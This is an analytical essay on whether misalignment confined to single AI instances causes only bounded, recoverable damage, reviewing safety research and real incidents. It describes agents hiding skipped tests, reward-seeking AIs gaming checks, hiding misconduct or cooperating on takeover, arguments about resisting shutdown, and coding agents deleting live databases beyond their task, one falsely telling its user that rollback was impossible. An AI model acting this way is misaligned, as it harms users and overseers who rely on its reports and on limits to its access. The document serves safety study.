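# Is the damage bounded when misalignment is confined to single AI instances?

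## What an AI instance is, and what it means for misalignment to stay in one

Misalignment is a central worry in AI safety research. An AI system is misaligned when it pursues something that its developer, operator or user did not ask for and would not endorse. Companies serve one trained network to the public through many separate copies, most of them short-lived, whereas much writing on misalignment pictures a single AI with one lasting goal. One copy can go wrong while the others work as intended. This has led to the reassuring argument that misaligned goals can perhaps do only limited and repairable damage if they appear only in particular copies and differ from copy to copy. The argument rests on five premises and on the meanings of "instance", "confined" and "bounded", and people use the last two in several senses.

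### One model, many runs

A large language model is the kind of network behind chatbots and coding agents. It consists mainly of a very long list of numbers, called weights. Developers set the weights by training the network on text and then on examples of the behaviour they want. The weights then stay fixed until someone trains the network again. Strictly speaking, a model is the network with one fixed set of weights.

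The model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it processes its context, which consists of the operator's instructions, the user's request, any files it has opened and its own earlier output. It uses the context to compute a probability for every token that could come next. A program then samples one token, meaning that it draws one at random according to those probabilities, and adds it to the context. The step then repeats. An agent works the same way, except that some of its output is commands. Surrounding software carries them out and adds the results to the context.

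An instance is one running copy of the model with its own context. It runs from its first input until it finishes or someone stops it. Two instances given the same request can diverge as soon as sampling picks a different token, and everything after that builds on the difference. Suppose the weights give a dishonest continuation a 1 in 1,000 chance at some point in a coding task. Out of a thousand runs, about one will continue dishonestly, even though all of them have the same weights and instructions.

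An AI instance is distinct from the machines that run it. Beckmann and Butlin (2026) note in *Where is the Mind?* that a single conversation may pass through servers in several places, while one chip handles many conversations in parallel. The philosopher David Chalmers, as recounted in *Are LLMs Persisting Interlocutors?*, compares this to an online shopping cart. Computers around the world implement the cart, but the shopper deals with a single cart that keeps its contents.

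The text in an instance's context connects its steps, and so do the intermediate results that the network computes and stores for each token and uses at every later step. Beckmann and Butlin count 64,000 separate links that Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, draws on at its next step after 100 tokens. Some of these links carry something like a plan. When researchers asked a Claude model, made by Anthropic, for a line to rhyme with "grab it", they found the word "rabbit" active inside the network before the model began the line.

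When the run ends, the service sooner or later frees that memory. The run doesn't change the weights, so by default the next instance starts with no trace of the last one. The run's effects on the world remain, including the answer a person read, the files it changed, and the messages it sent. The developer may also keep a log and train later models on it. Some products include a memory store for later runs to read. A channel is anything that outlasts a run and can influence later runs.

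A run can also be resumed after it ends. If someone feeds a saved transcript back into the same model, the network recomputes very nearly the same internal state, including any plans it hadn't yet written out. Beckmann and Butlin explain that services do this routinely when they move a conversation between servers. With a different model, the plan may not come back, and the rhyme might end in "habit" instead.

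### Confined in what sense

Suppose a coding agent is asked to fix a bug and get every test to pass. One test keeps failing, so the agent marks it as skipped and reports success. It is now trying to hide the failure, which nobody asked it to do.

Calling this misalignment "confined to one instance" could mean that no other run has the goal, that nothing pursues the goal once the run is over, or that the run has no channel to any other run. These meanings are easy to confuse, but any one of them can be true while the other two are false.

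Suppose the agent also leaves behind a small script that deletes the failing test's line from the log every night. No other run shares the agent's goal of hiding the failure, but the script keeps hiding it after the run ends, and later agents read the altered log and build on broken code.

Suppose a thousand agents each work on a separate task in one shared code repository, and each skips its own failing test to get its task marked as done. Each agent's goal expires when its task closes, but all thousand have the same kind of goal, and the repository is a channel between them.

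In the final case, each agent runs in its own isolated environment, and nothing from it reaches any other agent. The agents may still all skip their failing tests, since they share weights and face the same kind of task. Each may also leave a program running that posts "all tests pass" to a customer's status page, which no agent reads.

Misalignment is instance-confined, in the strict sense, if it is present in one run and other runs neither share it nor receive it from that run. The nightly script fits this definition because no other run took over the goal. A goal can therefore persist after its instance ends and still be instance-confined.

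### Bounded in what sense

"Bounded" is also ambiguous. It can mean that no single run can do more than some amount of harm, B, or that N misaligned runs together can do no more than N times B. It can also mean that the harm is recoverable, meaning that people can notice it and repair it without overburdening those affected.

A cap of B on the harm from any one run does not imply a cap of N × B on the harm from N runs. Let H(S) be the harm done by a set S of runs. Even if H({i}) ≤ B for every run i, the second cap requires assuming that harms at most add up, so that H(S ∪ T) ≤ H(S) + H(T) for any two separate groups of runs S and T. That assumption can fail. Suppose a company keeps its customer records in two places. If one run deletes one copy, staff restore it from the other for $50. If two runs delete both copies on the same night, the records are gone and the company loses $1 million,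 although B is $50 and N × B is only $100.

Even when harms only add up, N × B limits the total damage only if something limits N, the number of misaligned runs. If each run does $50 of damage, 20 million of them do $1 billion.

Limiting the size of a harm doesn't make it recoverable either. If an agent e-mails a patient's diagnosis to the wrong person, a court might value the harm at a few thousand dollars, but no payment will make the recipient forget the diagnosis. A corrupted database might cost far more but be restored from backup by morning. Recovery depends as much on noticing the harm as on being able to repair it. The agent has hidden the skipped test, which would take only minutes to fix if somebody noticed it.

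### Ten thousand agents on one problem

The deleted backups are a small case of two runs doing together what neither could do alone. A much larger case, which was fully authorized, produced the solution to the Navier–Stokes problem that OpenAI published on September 8, 2026. The problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics, is whether the equations of fluid flow can break down and produce infinite speeds. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the successful group had on the order of 10,000 agents working at once and reached the answer about 88 hours after the first agents started.

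The staff split the agents into groups whose members could message each other, and gave some groups the versions of the problem that call for a proof and others the versions that call for a disproof. Nearly 100 agents first took roughly 50 hours to settle a related question about the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity. The staff then moved agents over from other problems and put the Euler solution into their prompts. Later they used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to gather the most useful insights from each group and share them with the other groups. The Navier–Stokes work used 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion output tokens.

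That averages around 41 tokens a second for each agent. At that pace, one agent would have needed about a century to produce the same output. OpenAI does not report having tried a single agent, and much of the output presumably went into dead ends, so a century is only a rough measure of the labour, and one run might have found the answer faster. Still, anyone who estimated B by watching one of these agents alone would have learned little about what 10,000 connected agents could do.

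What a user types in one run can reach later runs through training, and the dispute over credit concerns this channel. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* reports that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working on the Euler equations with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, had put drafts into Codex and asked OpenAI whether its model had trained on them. OpenAI denies that its staff or agents saw the pair's work before its release, but cannot rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products helped improve its models.

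Partway through, OpenAI moved the agents onto a further-trained version of the model. The prompts and messages carried over the aim of solving the problem, so it outlasted the weights the agents had started with.

### What has the goal

This makes it harder to say what a goal belongs to, and philosophers and AI researchers disagree about it.

One answer is that an AI instance is a single run of a model. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that people talk to virtual entities tied to the memory of one conversation, and that these have "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires". *Tools, Agents, and Sycophantic Things* uses the same unit for practical reasons, because talk of intentions helps predict what happens within one chat and by default nothing carries over to the next. The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks even one conversation is too large a unit, because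 each step inherits only the transcript and the weights from the step before. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the stored intermediate results carry over far more than that, and the "rabbit" finding supports them, at least for a plan that spans a line of verse.

Another answer is the model as a whole. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, writes in *The Pando Problem* (2025) that this is probably the most common assumption in AI safety, where people ask whether "the model" will copy itself out of the data centre. Chalmers rejects this answer, arguing that a model is an abstract object, does not change during a conversation, and behaves so differently across contexts that no single set of beliefs and desires fits it.

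That objection is somewhat weaker if the varied behaviour is a performance. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes a language model as something like an author and the helpful Assistant as a character it has learned to write. The paper leaves open whether there is any agency behind the character. On what it calls the "shoggoth" view, the network has alien aims and plays the Assistant only to achieve them. The same agent would then be behind every run, and a goal that seemed confined to one run would be present in all of them but visible only in that one. On the opposite "operating system" view, the network is a neutral simulator and any goals belong to the character. On the intermediate "router" view, a simple mechanism chooses among characters. If a developer trained the system to hold users' attention, the mechanism could keep switching characters until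 one worked, and the system would pursue engagement even though none of its characters had that aim.

If the characters are what matter, the natural unit is the model in a kind of context, since context strongly influences which character appears. Experiments support treating characters as real and repeatable. Researchers who trained a model on insecure code found that it became malicious on unrelated topics too. Others traced the change to particular directions in the network's internal activity, and could bring out or suppress the malice by adding or subtracting activity along them. Lu and colleagues, whose work Beckmann and Butlin also discuss, had models play 275 roles. In one model, Google's Gemma 2 27B, four dimensions accounted for 70% of the variation between roles. Beckmann and Butlin conclude that a persona, whether within one instance or across all the instances that adopt it,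 is as good a candidate for the unit as the instance itself.

I would put less weight on the insecure-code result here than its fame suggests.

The training changed the weights, so the change was present in every later run. This shows that a character can recur across runs, but it doesn't show whether one that appears by chance in a single run will recur.

Kulveit doubts that there is one right way to divide AI systems into individuals. Pando is an aspen grove in Utah with around 47,000 genetically identical trunks on one root system. Felling one trunk leaves the others standing, but the shared roots make the grove a single organism. Whether to count the trunks or the grove depends on the purpose. For AI, *The Pando Problem* includes other candidates for the individual: a family of successive models, a character that someone moves to new weights by retraining, or even all current AIs together.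 Kulveit warns that people who assume a human-like self credit AI systems with steadier goals than they have. Kulveit thinks they also overlook the possibility that very similar systems could coordinate without exchanging a message, each treating its own choice as evidence of what the others will choose. Kulveit supports this possibility with analogies and stories, and guesses that experiments could already show some of this coordination.

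The question was still open in November 2026, when *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026) proposed separating what a self is from how many copies of it exist. Under that proposal, two systems can realise the same self and still be two separate subjects. Similarly, two coding agents could hide their failed tests because of the same disposition and still be two separate runs, each doing its own damage.

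The disagreement is partly about words, but part of it can be measured. Someone could run the coding agent a thousand times on the same task with the same context, then change the context and run it another thousand times. If one run hides the failed test in the original context and none does in the other, the tendency belongs to the model in that context, and chance determined which run showed it. Stopping that run ends one attempt to hide a failed test, but later runs in the same context are still just as likely to try it.

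## The argument that the damage is bounded, premise by premise

Someone can accept that stopping one bad run leaves the next just as likely to go wrong, and still find short-lived misalignment reassuring. What matters then is how much harm the separate attempts add up to. In its strongest form, the argument supposes that misalignment is instance-confined and rests on five premises:

1. What one run can do before it ends is limited and can be repaired (the recovery premise).
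2. The harm a run has done stops growing when the run ends (the no-growth premise).
3. Nothing goes on pursuing a run's goal after the run ends (the no-carry-over premise).
4. One run's misalignment makes misalignment in other runs no more likely (the independence premise).
5. The harm summed over all runs stays tolerable (the aggregation premise).

The conclusion is that such misalignment does bounded and recoverable damage, with a ceiling on all runs together as well as on each one.

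Under the recovery premise, the harm when a run stops is at most B. Under the no-growth premise, that harm doesn't rise above B afterwards. The no-carry-over premise rules out successors that would do further harm on the run's behalf, such as a script or a person the run has persuaded. Under the independence premise, bad runs don't all happen at once, and under the aggregation premise, a limit on the harm from each run implies a limit on the total.

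That last step comes close to assuming the conclusion, so the other four premises have to make it believable. Suppose a service runs a million instances a day, one in 100,000 is misaligned, and each misaligned instance does $50 of damage that never grows. If the harms add up, the expected damage is $500 a day. If instances become misaligned independently, the daily number stays near ten and exceeds thirty less than once in ten million days. Without independence, the same average could come from about 270 years with no misaligned instances, followed by one day on which all million are misaligned and do $50 million of damage. Any harm that requires many instances acting together would add to that total.

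We can't infer whether runs are independent from the fact that one past failure was confined to a single instance, because independence concerns how likely the next failure is.

### Where the parts come from

Nobody seems to have published the whole argument, and its parts come from people who were mostly working on other problems. *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026), written by Alex Mallen for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, is the fullest recent case that this sort of misalignment is safer, and it mainly supports the recovery premise. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), by the philosopher David Thorstad, supports the same premise by examining how bad a misaligned goal is likely to be. *Low stakes alignment* (2021), by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, comes closest to the aggregation premise. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*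 (2019), by Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, comes closest to proving the no-carry-over premise. None of these works makes a separate case for the no-growth or independence premises.

Among developers, Anthropic has come closest to using part of the argument. Its *Sabotage Risk Report* of February 2026 assesses the risk that its model Claude Opus 4.6 will, by its own actions, contribute to a later catastrophe, and separates two kinds of misalignment. A model with a coherent misaligned goal pursues it across many situations and hides it. A model with context-dependent misalignment takes on a dangerous goal in a narrow set of interactions, and elsewhere does nothing to further or conceal it. Anthropic finds it very unlikely that the model has a coherent dangerous goal. It calls its case against the context-dependent kind somewhat weaker, because that case depends more on which scenarios the testers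 tried.

Anthropic takes this as more reason to trust its test results, since a model with no lasting goal to protect is unlikely to be resisting its testers systematically. It doesn't argue that this limits the damage, or that the remaining context-dependent misalignment would be harmless if left alone. It relies on monitoring and security to deal with that misalignment, and puts the overall risk at "very low but not negligible".

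In 2025 Anthropic reached a similar position on an earlier model, Claude Opus 4. It was moderately confident that the model had no consistent, coherent dangerous goals, and found this reassuring but not sufficient on its own. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed that assessment and agreed that the risk was low. Its main disagreement was that the model could in theory be doing a good deal of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that the evaluations would not make obvious, though METR thought this unlikely. But if such an instinct came from the weights, it could affect many runs without the model planning anything in any of them.

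There is some evidence that misalignment tends to be patchy. Anthropic reports that when its researchers tried to build misaligned models on purpose, one model misbehaved unacceptably, but inconsistently from one setting to another. Models trained to lie about certain topics readily admitted it when pressed. When researchers used heavy-handed training to give a model a lasting hidden objective, they needed another round of intensive training to stop it from confessing. These models were mostly less capable than Opus 4.6. The results also show only that misbehavior varied between settings, not that it was confined to a single run.

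### AIs that only want to do well on the current task

Mallen starts from misbehaviour that is already routine. AIs write code that recognises the test cases and returns the expected answers, train on test data, and play down problems in their own work. Mallen thinks this increasingly resembles "fitness-seeking", a family of motives centred on performing well in training and evaluations. A reward-seeker, the standard case, wants a high reward for its current episode, the stretch that training scores as one unit. Other fitness-seekers might want each action reinforced, or might want developers to deploy them.

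Mallen compares these AIs with a "classic schemer", which fakes good behaviour throughout training so that it can later pursue one goal on a global scale. Every instance of a schemer has the same goal, so they can work together. Instances of a reward-seeker have separate goals, since each wants its own reward, and one would report another if that earned it reward. For example, an agent reviewing code in which another agent had hidden a skipped test would have no reason to keep quiet about it.

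The number of actions in an episode also matters. Taking over a company or a country requires many steps, and an agent that can take only a few actions per episode can't get far enough for a takeover to raise its reward. Many fitness-seekers also don't care what happens years from now, so they have less reason to plant failures in future systems, which lends some support to the no-carry-over premise.

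Fitness-seekers often want things that developers can easily provide. For example, a developer can give an agent a high score with almost no effort, so the agent has little need to fight anyone for it. Most fitness-seekers would also lose out by waiting for a better opportunity, so they tend to misbehave early and visibly, while people can still respond. This supports the recovery premise, since people can't repair harm they haven't noticed. The main exception is an AI that wants its own patterns of thought to stay in use. It may hide another instance's misconduct for fear that developers would withdraw or retrain the whole model.

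None of this shows that the instances are independent. The ten thousand reward-seekers have separate goals of the same kind, like the thousand agents in the shared repository that each skipped a failing test. Selfishness makes them less likely to conspire, but it doesn't reduce how often they fail.

Mallen concludes that fitness-seekers still pose serious risks. The most immediate is bad work that looks good. An agent that wants a high score has reason to do well only where someone might check. Research on making AI more capable is comparatively easy to check, because people can run an experiment and see whether performance rises, but safety research and strategy are much harder. Companies that hand both to fitness-seekers could therefore get faster AI progress along with safety plans that only look sound. This could go badly without any takeover attempt, and the errors could appear in thousands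 of separate pieces of work before anyone noticed.

If small rewards satisfy an agent, an outsider or another AI with larger aims could easily bribe it to help them. Mallen also worries that an ambitious goal could arise in one instance and spread to others, a danger that Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* discusses separately. A sufficiently capable fitness-seeker might decide that seizing control of its reward is more dependable than leaving it to people. Selfish agents could cooperate on a takeover if it benefited all of them.

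Visible misbehaviour may not help for long either, because developers under pressure may train against the cheating they can see and end up with an AI that cheats less visibly.

Whether the damage is bounded also depends heavily on how large an agent takes its task to be. An agent asked to improve one training method on a small budget has less to gain from subversion than one asked to "advance the frontier of AI capabilities". Mallen suggests that if developers trained agents on how well a whole deployment went, each agent might treat the entire deployment as its own episode and cooperate with all the others. Something similar could happen to a group like the one that worked on the Navier–Stokes problem if training scored its 10,000 agents on their joint result, since even selfish agents would then have reason to cooperate.

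Mallen calls the analysis speculative, and most of it is reasoning about future systems. The reasoning about episode length best supports the recovery premise, but it weakens as companies give agents longer and larger tasks. Holden Karnofsky raised a similar hope earlier about AIs that are short-sighted, narrow or unambitious, in *High-level hopes for AI alignment* on the blog Cold Takes. He thought such systems might get people "pretty far", but guessed that AIs without those limits would eventually be more powerful. Whether developers stay with the safer kind would then depend on how cautious they are.

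### When no small set of decisions matters much

Unlike Mallen, whose case depends on what AIs want, Christiano makes assumptions about the situation they are in. He calls a situation "low-stakes" if people care very little about any small number of the AI's decisions and care only about its average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it. If the AI starts behaving badly in such a situation, its developers train it on the new cases, and its behaviour improves before anything irreversible happens.

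In the formal version, an AI makes T decisions in a row. Let U[t](y) be the expected utility, a measure of how well things go overall, if the AI gives output y at step t and then acts as an aligned model would from then on. Let ρ be the most that the choice of a single output can change U. Let k be the delay in learning, so that by decision t + k the developers have been able to train the AI on everything up to step t. The aim is to keep the AI's total shortfall, compared with an aligned model, to at most a constant times ρ × k × √T.

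The limit is reassuring mainly because it grows with the square root of the number of decisions. With ρ = $50 and k = 100, and leaving out the constant, the limit after a million decisions is 50 × 100 × 1,000, or $5 million, which is $5 a decision. After 100 million decisions it is $50 million, or 50 cents a decision. The total damage has no fixed ceiling, because it can keep rising for as long as people use the system, but the limit on the average loss per decision shrinks.

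To derive this, Christiano compares the AI's actual decisions with aligned ones, step by step. If y\* is the aligned output at step t, the actual output y falls short of it by U[t](y\*) − U[t](y). Each decision starts from the world the previous one produced, so these amounts add up exactly to the total shortfall. Known results about learning from a stream of decisions then limit the sum to the order of √T, provided that the training loss is convex, meaning roughly bowl-shaped, with no low points other than the lowest. Neural networks don't satisfy that condition, but Christiano gives informal reasons to expect a similar limit for them.

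The recovery premise holds by definition in this setting. The setting also covers harm that grows, because U counts everything that follows from a decision, however late. If a decision starts a slowly spreading harm, the total loss is large, and ρ must be at least that large. This also applies when harms are worse together than the sum of each alone. In the earlier example of the deleted customer records, ρ must be at least $1 million, because that is roughly what the second deletion costs once the first copy is gone.

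Christiano's bound doesn't require failures to be independent. He describes ρ × k as the total damage AI systems can do before retraining, which already covers the case where every decision in that interval goes wrong together. Because copies of a model share their faults, the low-stakes setting is the most robust support for the aggregation premise.

The assumptions are demanding, though. Besides a small ρ, the setting requires that AI systems can't quickly corrupt the training process or take resources out of human control. Retraining also needs an objective that gives bad decisions a bad score. The agent that hid its skipped test would get a good score from anyone who looked only at the test results, and retraining on that score would make the next agent more likely to do the same. Christiano chose the low-stakes setting to isolate the problem of finding a good objective, and doesn't claim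 to have solved it. He also warns that the setting can still be frightening, because where people can't understand what AIs are doing, things can get worse in "a thousand tiny pieces" without any single disastrous decision.

### An agent with nothing to gain outside its episode

In the low-stakes setting, an AI may want power but can't take it quickly. Cohen and colleagues describe an agent, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), that has no use for power. It exists only as mathematics, because running it in full would mean simulating the whole world many times.

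BoMAI's computer stands in a sealed room with a human operator. BoMAI prints text on a screen, and the operator types back text and a reward between 0 and 1. If someone presses the button that opens the door, the episode ends before the door moves, and any remaining steps earn a reward of zero. BoMAI chooses its actions only to maximise reward within the current episode. It can't affect the outside world until the operator leaves, and by then it has received all of the episode's reward, so power over the outside world wouldn't help it get more.

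For this to work, BoMAI must also believe it. It learns about the world from experience, and a dangerous belief could fit that experience perfectly. BoMAI might suppose that its true reward is whatever number the computer's memory ends up holding. It would then have a reason to trick the operator into doing something after leaving the room that would lead someone to alter the memory. As long as nobody has altered the memory, BoMAI can't learn from experience that this belief is wrong.

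Cohen and colleagues deal with this by favouring beliefs that need little memory. BoMAI can predict what happens in the room while treating the outside world as unchanging until the episode ends. Predicting how outside events affect the current reward means tracking those events too, which should take more memory. So the design multiplies a belief's starting weight by β, a number below 1, for every cell of working memory the belief uses during an episode. They prove that BoMAI eventually settles permanently on beliefs that give it no reason to interfere outside the room, with a probability that approaches 1 as β approaches zero.

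The proof assumes that no information leaves the closed room and that nobody has tampered with the computer. It also assumes that the truth is among the possibilities BoMAI considers, which is why no real computer could run BoMAI. The most doubtful assumption is that dangerous beliefs which predict accurately always need more memory than the truth does. As evidence, Cohen and colleagues found that among the better agents on a public leaderboard, those in larger environments used more memory, but this falls well short of establishing the assumption. The result also holds only in the long run, and Cohen and colleagues offer informal reasons for optimism about the period before BoMAI settles on safe beliefs.

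The result supports the no-carry-over premise because BoMAI, which remembers earlier episodes and could use that memory to continue an old goal, has no reason to do so. It is equally indifferent to any harm it causes outside, so the result doesn't support the recovery or no-growth premises. If the operator asks for a cancer treatment, BoMAI has an incentive to propose a convincing one, whether or not it works. Cohen and colleagues don't regard such deception as dangerous, because people could discover the fault and try again. That assumes the harm is recoverable, which is what the recovery premise was supposed to show.

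They take blackmail more seriously. BoMAI could demand a high reward by threatening damage outside the room. They reply that it can act there only through the operator, who could defeat the threat by doing nothing after leaving.

A coding agent is in almost the opposite position. It changes files and sends messages during its run, and its score may depend on the results. Outside influence can be very useful to it within a single episode, so wanting nothing beyond the episode is a much weaker safeguard than it is with BoMAI.

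### Misaligned in some respect

Even an agent that can act outside its episode, or whose goal outlives its run, might do little harm if its goal is modest. Thorstad points out that an AI that valued people drinking green tea slightly too much would count as misaligned, since nobody wanted it to have that preference. But nobody would expect it to overthrow a government to promote tea drinking. An AI would need a much more extreme fault to be a threat on that scale. It might give far too little weight to the harm of disempowering people ("catastrophic underweighting", in Thorstad's terms), or it might value some other goal so highly that an achievable amount of it outweighed that harm ("rapid swamping").

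Thorstad criticises an argument based on instrumental convergence, the idea that power helps with almost any goal, so AIs with almost any goal will seek it. Money would help most people get what they want, but few would rob a bank for it, because they also care about other things. Even fewer want to rule the world. Similarly, an AI may not seek power even if power would be useful to it, and if it does, it may not go far enough to disempower humanity. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* says that a perfectly consistent maximiser may well come to want control over everything, but makes exceptions for goals that are easy to satisfy or concern only the near future. Both exceptions could apply to an agent that just wants its task marked as done.

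Thorstad also challenges a mathematical argument that AIs will avoid being shut down, which matters here because the premises all assume that runs end. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved, roughly, that if you shuffle an agent's rewards among the possible outcomes, at least as many of the shufflings favour keeping options open as favour closing them off. Shutdown closes off every option. Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave and where it can only do harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has enough states, the same theorem implies that at least as many shufflings favour going there as favour staying out. A sensible agent would presumably treat the states in Dreamland as much the same, but then the number of available states is not a good guide to what it will do. This weakens one argument that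 AIs will resist shutdown, but doesn't show that they will accept it.

Some of Thorstad's evidence is weak. He told GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, and it refused for sensible moral reasons. This shows that the model could recognise an atrocity when someone described one to it, but it is less informative about what an agent does halfway through a difficult task, when nobody has asked the question.

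The distinction between weak and strong misalignment still helps the recovery premise, because it removes one reason to expect a typical misaligned run to aim at catastrophe. It does little for the other premises. An agent with no interest in power can still delete a database that is in its way, and a million agents with the same small fault can together do a great deal of damage. Thorstad's argument is also about what a wide range of agents would probably do, so it allows for rare exceptions. If one run in a billion had an extreme goal, a service with a million runs a day would average one such run about every three years.

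## Actions that cannot be undone

A run can do permanent damage without an extreme goal if it deletes, sends or breaks something in a way that nobody can undo, and a single command may be enough. The recovery premise, that one run can do only limited and repairable harm before it ends, therefore depends heavily on what an agent's commands can affect.

Some actions are easy to reverse. If an agent rewrites a file in a version-control system, which keeps every earlier version, a programmer can restore the old text in seconds. Other actions are more disruptive to reverse. If an agent deletes a company's database, the company may recover everything from a backup kept elsewhere after a day offline. Some losses are permanent for one victim, as when a family's only copies of its photographs are deleted, and a few are permanent for everyone, as when a species dies out.

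Whether harm is recoverable also depends on who suffers it. A bank might recover from a day offline, but a small shop that is nearly out of money might not. Permanent harm can also be small. Deleting the only copy of a holiday snapshot can't be undone, but it does most people little harm.

### One deletion by two routes

In April 2026, an AI agent that should have been working only in a test environment deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Tech.co's *An AI Agent Wiped an Entire Company Database* wrongly says that Anthropic operates Cursor, which is another company's product.

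The agent encountered a login that didn't match and decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. It searched for an access token, which works like a password, and found one in an unrelated file. Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that his staff had created the token to add and remove web domains. They didn't know it could also delete live data. The deletion took nine seconds, and Euronews (2026) reported that PocketOS was down for more than 30 hours.

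Railway, which hosted the database, carried out the command because the token was valid. Mahmoud Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explains that customers who deleted a volume from the web dashboard had 48 hours to cancel, but a deletion sent through the API, the interface that programs use, took effect at once. It also hid the customer's backups. But Railway keeps further copies at another site in case of disaster, and it recovered all of the data. An OECD incident entry, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), still lists "significant data loss" despite the recovery.

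The same deletion of the same volume was easy to reverse by one route and apparently permanent by the other, regardless of the length of the run. Another Railway customer had already discovered this on April 13. In *Postgress volume lost*, antjanlaban (2026) described using the same API command to delete one of two volumes and picking the wrong one. The post doesn't mention an AI agent. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent. That answer may have been wrong, or Railway may have made an effort for PocketOS, whose story had spread widely on social media, that it didn't make for every customer.

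### What other agents have deleted

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing an agent from the coding platform Replit when it deleted his live database, even though he had declared a code freeze, meaning that nothing should change. According to Fortune (2025), the database held data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. The agent wrote that it had destroyed months of work "in seconds", and wrongly told Lemkin that he couldn't roll the database back to an earlier state. Analytics India Magazine reported this claim as fact, but the rollback worked and Lemkin recovered his data. The Stack points out that Replit's documentation already described a rollback covering database changes. If Lemkin had believed the agent, he would have given up on data he could still recover.

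The programmer Alexey Grigorev had a narrower escape in February 2026. He gives an unusually detailed account in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, written under the name alexeyondata. He ran a course platform, DataTalks.Club, that held two and a half years of students' work. He managed its servers with Terraform, a program that keeps a list of the machines and databases it controls and can create or destroy all of them with one command.

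Grigorev had changed computers and left the list on the old one. When Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, ran Terraform for a different project, Terraform found no list and started building duplicates of everything. Grigorev stopped it and asked the agent to remove only the duplicates. Meanwhile he fetched the old list. The agent unpacked it, so Terraform's list now described the real platform, and then proposed destroying everything on the list because this would be "cleaner and simpler". Grigorev thought that sounded logical and let it go ahead.

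Grigorev's database was deleted about an hour after he started work, along with all the automatic backups he could see. Staff at Amazon's cloud service found a copy that his console didn't show, and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. One table had 1,943,200 rows. Grigorev now pays about 10% more for his cloud service, because he upgraded his support plan to get a faster answer. He says the incident was his own fault. The agent had advised him to keep the two projects separate, but he overruled it to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

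The Mythic Society in Bengaluru, India, which photographs ancient inscriptions, was less lucky. The fullest account of its loss comes from a security blog, The CyberSec Guru's *Anatomy of a Catastrophe*, and is less reliable than Grigorev's first-hand account. On July 19, 2026, the project's director asked Claude Code to clear a cache of temporary files. The agent wrote a delete command with a placeholder for the name of each cache folder. Because of a mistake with quotation marks, the computer filled in the placeholder before it had a value, which turned the command into an instruction to delete everything from the top of the file system down.

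The command ran for about four minutes and also reached the computer's Windows drives. The blog suggests that it gained administrator rights while running, but deletion commands don't do that, so it more likely had broad access from the start. The drives physically clear deleted data to stay fast, so the recovery software failed. The society lost roughly 15% of its archive, including the only photographs of some sites. The Hindu's *Bengaluru’s inscriptions* reports that renovators have destroyed some of the city's inscribed stones. If the lost photographs included any of those stones, the loss is small but permanent for everyone.

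Private users have had similar accidents. Willison (2025) quotes a deletion command from Claude Code that ended with a stray item standing for the user's entire home folder. In February 2026, according to NDTV's *I Nearly Had A Heart Attack*, another Anthropic agent deleted 15 years of an investor's family photographs while tidying up temporary files. Standard recovery tools failed, but a feature of Apple's online storage restored the photographs.

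This list excludes the reported deletion of a finished season of the Swedish reality series *The Challenge Sverige* because the broadcaster, TV4, investigated and found human error, a failed backup and no AI, as *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reports. In October 2026 several outlets had blamed an AI agent, including Futurism in *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* (Landymore, 2026). The story came from unnamed sources in the newspaper Aftonbladet, and *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026) noted that TV4 had confirmed only a technical breakdown. The raw footage survives, so the editors can cut the season again, and the premiere has moved to 2027.

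People and ordinary software can destroy as much as a misaligned AI instance with the same access. In 2024 Google's cloud service deleted the systems of an Australian fund with $124 billion in assets. The fund would have lost all the data it stored there if it had not kept a backup with another company, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra* (2024).

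The AI cases were mistakes by agents that were trying to get a job done. They show what a short run can destroy, but they aren't evidence of hostile goals. The agents at Replit and PocketOS came closest to misalignment, since each did something drastic that nobody had asked for, whereas the Mythic Society's agent was attempting exactly what its user wanted. The Replit agent later wrote that it had "panicked", but explanations a model produces after the event are poor evidence of what caused it. We can't estimate from these cases how often agents' deletions are permanent, because people mostly publicise the dramatic ones.

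These incidents do show how little the length of a run matters. PocketOS lost its database in nine seconds and recovered everything, whereas the Mythic Society permanently lost part of its archive in four minutes. Mallen's argument that short episodes make AIs safer was about takeovers, which need many steps, but deleting a database needs only one. Short runs limit what an agent can build far more than what it can destroy. Length still matters somewhat, because a longer run gives an agent more chances to come across a stray token, and stopping the Mythic Society's command after ten seconds would presumably have saved most of the files.

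### The argument from ruin

Most of these victims got their data back, but averaging the occasional permanent loss against what agents earn or save can go badly wrong. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, explain the problem with this kind of averaging. They use "ruin" for an outcome that ends the process, so that no later gain can make up for it. A gambler who has lost everything, for example, can't place another bet. Mathematicians call such an outcome an absorbing barrier, because a process that reaches it stays there.

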